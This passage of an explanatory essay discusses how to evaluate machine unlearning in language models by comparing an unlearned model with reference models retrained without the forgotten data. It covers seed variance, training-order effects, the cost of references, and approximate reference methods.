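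Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with a model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was smaller for larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

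Testers should therefore examine R as carefully as M. The test by Deeb and Roger, which fine-tunes a model on some facts and then tests it on others, works well for this because it doesn't need a reference model.

### Many equally valid references

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the documents in random order, so retraining on the same filtered data gives a different R. Partly for this reason, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not call its own reference a gold standard. Its reference depends on one training recipe, and other models trained without the forgotten data may be just as valid.

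Suppose five references, trained with different random seeds, answer 22%, 24%, 25%, 27% and 29% of the test questions correctly, and M answers 28%. M appears to know something extra if we compare it only with the first reference, and less if we compare it only with the fifth. Its score is within the range of the five, so there is no evidence that M has any target knowledge.

If such scores follow a bell curve, a sixth reference would exceed about 32% only one time in twenty, so an M that scored 36% would need another explanation. If we don't assume a bell curve, we need more references. If M is no different from n references, it has a one in n + 1 chance of scoring highest. With three references, as in many of the experiments by Roland and colleagues, that chance is 25%, and getting it down to 5% takes 19 references.

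The definition can allow for this variation by treating R as a random draw from the training procedure and averaging the simulator's success rate over the draws. Choosing the best reference for each question would be too lenient, just as choosing a different simulator for each question would be.

M's training history adds another complication. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study local unlearning, in which a method adjusts a model using only the data to be forgotten. They prove, for a simple kind of model (linear regression) trained in stages, that no such method can always bring the model close to one retrained without that data.

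The proof compares two models that learned from the same datasets in different orders. Their weights differ slightly at the start. Gradient ascent, which changes a model so that it fits the forgotten data worse, multiplies part of this difference at every step. For example, a difference of 0.01 that grows by 10% a step exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The models' predictions also move apart, so after enough steps they can't both be close to the same R.

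Language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters behaved similarly. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four datasets, one after another, with the one to be forgotten placed first, second, third or last, and then applied the same unlearning. The forgotten dataset taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. The change in mathematics scores after unlearning also varied by more than 20 points depending on the order.

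The result doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for unlearning during training. It also doesn't make R a bad standard for judging M. But a local method that worked on one model may fail on another that learned the same data in a different order, so testers have to check each M separately. R should go through the same training stages as M, in the same order, with only the target documents missing.

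### Why not release the reference?

If R is good enough to compare with M, the developer could release R instead. This is probably the best choice for a new open-weight model with no legitimate need for the subject, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost no measurable general knowledge.

A developer may need M as well as R because a vaccine laboratory wants the virology that the public version lacks, or may have trained M before anybody thought of filtering. In the first case, producing R takes little extra compute if the developer trains it first. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could start with filtered data and add the restricted subject later for trusted users. R is then an earlier checkpoint of M, and both are useful products.

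If M already exists, a small R may be enough to test the unlearning method. The developer trains small models with and without the subject, applies the method to those trained with it, and checks whether they then match those trained without it. Lee and colleagues did this with Korean and arithmetic. The result is evidence about the method, and applying it to M assumes that nothing important changes with size. Testing several sizes makes this more plausible, but if very large models can learn the subject from a few documents the filter missed, tests on small ones would not reveal this.

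A full-size R is easier to justify if the developer can reuse it for many later models. If R costs as much as a full training run and the developer uses it to check 20 fine-tuned or compressed versions of M, its cost per check is 5% of a run. A fixed R also keeps the baseline from drifting over successive releases, though the developer will need a new one when newer models become much more capable in general.

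The developer can also keep R internal and use it only for audits. An outside auditor could run the same attacks on M and R without the developer publishing either model. This would suit a developer who considers R too weak to sell, but the auditor would need to check how the developer filtered the data. If domain data remained in R's training set, M would seem to reveal less about the domain than it does.

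### References that avoid retraining

Some methods replace R with an estimate of how R would behave. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) does this for image classifiers, using labelled images that were never in the training data. Suppose the model has to forget three pictures of cats and one of a dog. The method picks three unseen pictures of cats and one of a dog, runs the original model on them, and averages its predictions. The result might be 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% other animals. Further training then pushes the predictions for all four forgotten pictures towards this average, while ordinary training on the remaining pictures preserves accuracy.

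The original model has seen the forgotten pictures, so it isn't a proper reference. Mirlach and colleagues argue that this matters little because they only run the model on unseen pictures and average its outputs. When they used a retrained model instead, they got similar targets, at least when they chose the forgotten pictures at random. They present the method as an approximation with no formal guarantee.

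This works for single records because the model is supposed to go on recognising cats, but it wouldn't work for a whole subject. A model with knowledge of how to make nerve agents will also make good predictions about an unseen nerve agent document, so its behaviour on unseen documents doesn't show how a model without that knowledge would behave. Pushing M towards those predictions would preserve the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

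The simulator also cannot use an estimate like this. The estimate is only an average over one batch of pictures, and repeating an adversary's attack in the ideal experiment requires an actual model.
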